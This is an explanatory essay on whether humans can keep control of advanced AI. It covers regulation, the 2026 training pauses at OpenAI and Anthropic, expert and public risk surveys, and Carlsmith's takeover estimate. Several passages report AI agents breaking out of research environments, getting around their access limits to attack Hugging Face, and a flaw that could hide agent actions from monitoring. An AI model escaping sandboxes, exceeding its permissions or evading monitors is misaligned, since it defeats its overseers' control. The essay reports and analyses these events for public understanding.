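The strongest general rule on oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, such as those companies use to choose job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them with a button or similar control. The person must also remain aware of automation bias, though Skitka's and Dratsch's results suggest awareness alone may not help much.

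An amending law that took effect in July postponed the deadline for companies to comply from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The Act exempts military systems.

The only safeguards against handing nuclear weapons over to AI are promises. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use the weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to automate part of a retaliatory launch, and a weaker state that is falling behind might want something similar. A government could also keep the promise formally while giving an officer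 only three minutes to approve an AI's recommendation.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Did developers stop in 2026?

With so few binding rules, it matters a great deal whether developers will stop voluntarily. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily halted some work, mostly reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success.

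| Company | What it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
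| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No published end date |

None of these pauses was a complete halt. During OpenAI's first pause, smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company wanted more evidence of alignment before it began the largest run. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's summer pause as temporary too.

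OpenAI used its September pause to look for security problems by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

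OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached users.

Anthropic's delay is a different kind of test because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the delay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors had good reason to want new products.

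*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, gives Anthropic little credit for the delay. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will be able to tell when training starts. Anthropic had also released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the products it could sell that quarter arrived on time. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but outsiders can't judge its size.

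Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. If a round of development takes 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by up to 12%, and a 90-day wait by up to 75%. The real effect would be smaller because older models could keep working during the wait. But if AI cut a round to 14 days, even a 14-day wait would double it, so the rule would matter most in a fast intelligence explosion. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* stresses that Anthropic presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

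These pauses are good evidence that leading developers will stop some work for a few weeks at real cost. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the pauses are poor evidence of whether developers would stop for a year or withdraw a product that customers depend on. In every case, the company itself decided when it was safe to resume.

### The pressure of rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The November delay is consistent with that report because Anthropic was then at or near the front, and nobody has yet seen what it would do if it were behind.

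KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei calling a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Rendall and colleagues think this kind of reasoning can produce the danger it fears. Ignoring safety is faster than attending to it, so a race favours careless developers and gives careful ones a reason to cut corners. Even developers who all mean well will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one decides for everybody. With six developers, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

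1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The 10% figure is invented, and real developers' errors wouldn't be independent, because they share evidence and hire the same experts. Even so, the direction of the effect is clear.

They also question whether there is a race with China. In public, China's government does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". The United States has also loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. But they warn that China may start racing if it believes America already is. Outsiders can't see secret programmes, so this evidence gives more reason to be cautious about claiming there is a race than to be confident there isn't one.

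Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about companies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices pressure competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

An agreement to slow down would need each side to verify what the other was doing. Rendall and colleagues expect verification to get harder, because better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They have more hope for joint research on safety, which could help even if every other agreement failed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now propose limits on how far AI should surpass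 human intelligence. Such limits seem hard to enforce without an agreed scale for intelligence.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic about human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they argue depends on what people let it do. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. They also think people can control AI without solving alignment, because companies can limit each system's access to what its task requires, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this oversight to make up more and more of human work.

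They think businesses will want such controls because an AI that nobody can control is a bad product. Driverless cars fit this account well. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. McKinsey's figure, which stayed at 37%, also suggests that buying agents is much easier than reorganising a company around them.

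The theory fits events inside the AI companies less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during testing, before any buyer or regulator could refuse them, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had never chosen to release. OpenAI had tried to limit their access, but they got around the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security work ended the attack and that OpenAI then strengthened its controls, as they would expect.

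The argument that organizations adopt AI slowly is weaker for AI developers. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but in less than two years Anthropic went from writing most of its code by hand to having Claude write over 90% of it. Anthropic develops Claude, uses it and does much of the oversight itself, so the delays that slow adoption elsewhere hardly apply. If recursive self-improvement happens, it will happen there first.

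Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore fits hospitals, banks and car fleets better than it fits the laboratories. Part of Amodei's proposed law is meant to address this gap. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either, according to Diario TI.

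## What experts and the public believe, and why they disagree

Whether governments pass laws like the one Amodei wants depends partly on how likely officials and voters think a disaster is. Pollsters and researchers have asked thousands of people that question, but hardly any asked specifically about a takeover. Small changes in wording can also affect the answers a lot.

### What AI researchers say

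The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The mean was much higher because some people gave very high figures. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

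These figures can't be converted into a probability of takeover. A plague that terrorists made with AI's help would count under this wording, even though no AI had gained any power. Respondents might also exclude a takeover that left everyone comfortable, if they didn't consider it as severe as extinction.

Other participants answered a version of the question that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, although this version covers only some of the ways AI could lead to the same outcome. The forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment made a similar mistake when they judged a more detailed story to be more probable.

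Low response rates are another problem. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the rate at 15% and suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That helps, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were.

AI Impacts published the next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

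The median's doubling from 5% to 10% looks more dramatic than it is. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when few people have changed their minds. Across all three versions of the question, only 51% of answers were 10% or higher, so the median barely reached 10%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

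AI Impacts collected the survey's answers in December 2024, some time before publishing them and before any of the 2026 incidents. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list of researchers.

Another pair of questions in the same survey shows how much such answers can depend on how the question is framed. Researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain it either.

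Researchers can believe that an AI disaster is possible and still worry more about other risks. In the 2024 survey, 46% of researchers thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI that makes false information easier to spread. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

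Two small polls came closer to the popular claim. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others considered the evidence very weak or declined to guess. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible. Both samples are too small to reveal much about opinion across the field, and "major risk" is very vague.

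### Forecasting panels

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions) about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

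| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts could differ fivefold about the risk this century only because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. The question is about deaths, so a bloodless takeover wouldn't count, while a war started by faulty military software could count even if no AI sought power.

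In an earlier tournament by the same institute, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Kauk notes that the estimates of superforecasters and experts differed by roughly a factor of ten. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but it is unclear how much that skill helps with an unprecedented event decades away.

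"Catastrophe" can also mean something far milder. IDM describes an MIT panel of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. One very bad cyberattack could meet that standard without people losing control to AI.

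### The public

The headline figure from Politico's September 2026 poll was that 63% of Americans see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which together make up the 63%. Interfax reports that another 22% saw very little risk or none, and 15% didn't know.

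The largest group within the 63% chose "moderate", a word that someone who puts the chance at one in twenty might well choose. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's wording, that AI "could destroy humanity one day", which is much weaker than saying it will.

Other polls got very different figures:

- In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% that it was likely to escape human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
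- In May and June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- In late September 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

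News probably explains some of this. Politico's pollsters began their survey days after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. But news can't easily explain why the figure was lower in June 2026 than in October 2025. The wording of the questions and who was asked seem to matter more. People can be "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat without thinking extinction is likely.

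The polls are more useful for showing what people fear. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous agents doing so. Only the second fear fits the popular claim of an AI takeover. In Jain's poll, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Experts are sometimes more alarmed than the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, the public put the chance at 35% and the median expert put it at 62%.

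### Personal estimates

People in the AI industry call their personal estimate of the probability of disaster p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%. LeCun gives no number but thinks doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

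Hinton doesn't take such figures, including his own, very seriously. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN.

The figures often refer to different events as well. Axios points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares three estimates from people who have worked at leading laboratories. Averaging them would be meaningless because their time frames and conditions differ. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction at over 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

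Details also get lost as the numbers spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) summarized Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "this decade". Shendruk's essay *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) gave it as "by 2030", which cut the period from about ten years to four. Shendruk's main complaint, which is fair, is that the number sounds scientific without any data behind it.

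Predictions of an AI takeover can't be checked against a track record the way weather forecasts can. When a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about one in ten such days, but there is no comparable record for AI takeovers. Suppose one person puts the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 50%, and none happens. The first gave that result a probability of 99% and the second 50%, so 75 years without a takeover would favour the first estimate by only about two to one. Surveys can show that many researchers take the risk seriously, which is a good reason to examine their arguments but doesn't establish that they are right.

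Repetition can make these guesses look better supported than they are. In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys. A chatbot's estimate may therefore repeat earlier estimates without adding independent evidence.

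### Carlsmith's calculation

Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to do better than a gut feeling by building his estimate from six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. By 2070, people can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its place in the world, at a reasonable cost: 65%
2. They have strong incentives to build it: 80%
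3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%

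0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The first five steps alone give 5.4%, which is one of the few published estimates of something close to a takeover.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. Raising the third and fifth steps from 40% to 60% each makes the product about 12%, while lowering each to 20% makes it 1.3%. These results differ by a factor of nine, though neither change would seem outrageous to a reader who had followed the arguments.

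Yudkowsky objects to this kind of calculation and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast was bad, but Silver had probably underestimated how much clearing the early hurdles would raise Trump's odds of clearing the later ones.

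Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle he avoids that error. But it is hard to fully imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened, and people are reluctant to write down probabilities as high as 98%. Someone who cautiously gives every step 80% will get an overall probability of 26% with six steps and 7% with twelve, even if the twelve steps describe the same events as the six.

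By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the risk to more than 10%, about double his first figure. The list is still useful because a critic can say which of the six numbers is wrong.

### Where the two sides part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where optimists and pessimists diverge. They used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI's risks, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, dated April 2018 to March 2026. The models then sorted the premises into facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values.

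On existential risk they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared nearly every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, over 9,000 pairs, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They set aside any disagreement that merely followed from another. The table compares what remained with the shares to expect if people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it:

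| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from another system's failure. LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and Yampolskiy replies that people couldn't try again after extinction.

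Of the five steps, the arguments mostly concern capability, motive and oversight. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, and next most often that technology is advancing faster than oversight. Optimists most often said there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Some added that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, as Pinker and LeCun have long argued.

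Fridman chose the podcast guests in the study, so they aren't a representative sample of experts. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they didn't check the later judgement of which premises clash. Koçak and colleagues have some outside support from an earlier project that had opposing experts argue for months. It also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes, and it ended with little agreement.

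Reactions to the July attack fit this pattern. Cotra and the writers who saw no "Skynet moment" mostly agree on what the agents did to Hugging Face, but they disagree about what a more capable group of agents would do. Another incident report would probably not change either side's view, but experiments on how training shapes a model's goals might change one side's.
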